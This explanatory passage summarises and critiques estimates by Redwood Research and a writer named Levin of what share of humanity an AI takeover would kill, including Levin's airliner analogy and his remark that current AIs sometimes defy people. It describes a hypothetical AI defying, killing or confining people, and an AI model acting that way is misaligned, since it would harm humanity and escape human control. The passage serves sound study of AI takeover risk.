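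| Active motives to kill or drastically change people | 4% |
| All causes, rounded | 25% |

Redwood Research estimates a 25 percent chance that the AI's industry kills a large share of humanity, including the 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The estimate starts from the 85 percent chance that the AI has some small reason to spare people. Redwood thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that this reason wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was in a race or never got round to acting on such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that the AI has a small motive to spare people and acts on it. Redwood then adjusts for AIs that care much more about people and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

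Levin, another writer on AI risk, disagreed with Redwood Research in 2026, arguing that the outcome would probably be much more extreme, with either few deaths or almost no survivors. He gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and futures in which an AI keeps a tiny number of people in something like a zoo. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die on average.

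Levin argues, in part, that people would resist, so an AI would either lose or have a reason to destroy them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can hold off a disaster for a while, but once they fail, deaths can rise quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers. Levin also doubts that an AI would calmly weigh human survival against distant galaxies, since today's AIs often seem confused or deliberately malicious when they defy people.

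The comparison with airliners is weak evidence about a whole species. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, so a large disaster can leave many people alive. Killing the last scattered survivors would also take deliberate effort, as RAND found for war and disease, and an AI might not bother once people could no longer resist. Levin's argument is stronger if the planet keeps getting hotter, because the heat would eventually reach those who survived the fighting.

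These percentages are all personal judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover. Redwood Research calls its notes low-effort and very speculative, and its result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance of slight concern. If that chance were the commenter's 10 to 15 percent, with the same 20 percent chance of failure, such concern would save people in only about one takeover in ten.
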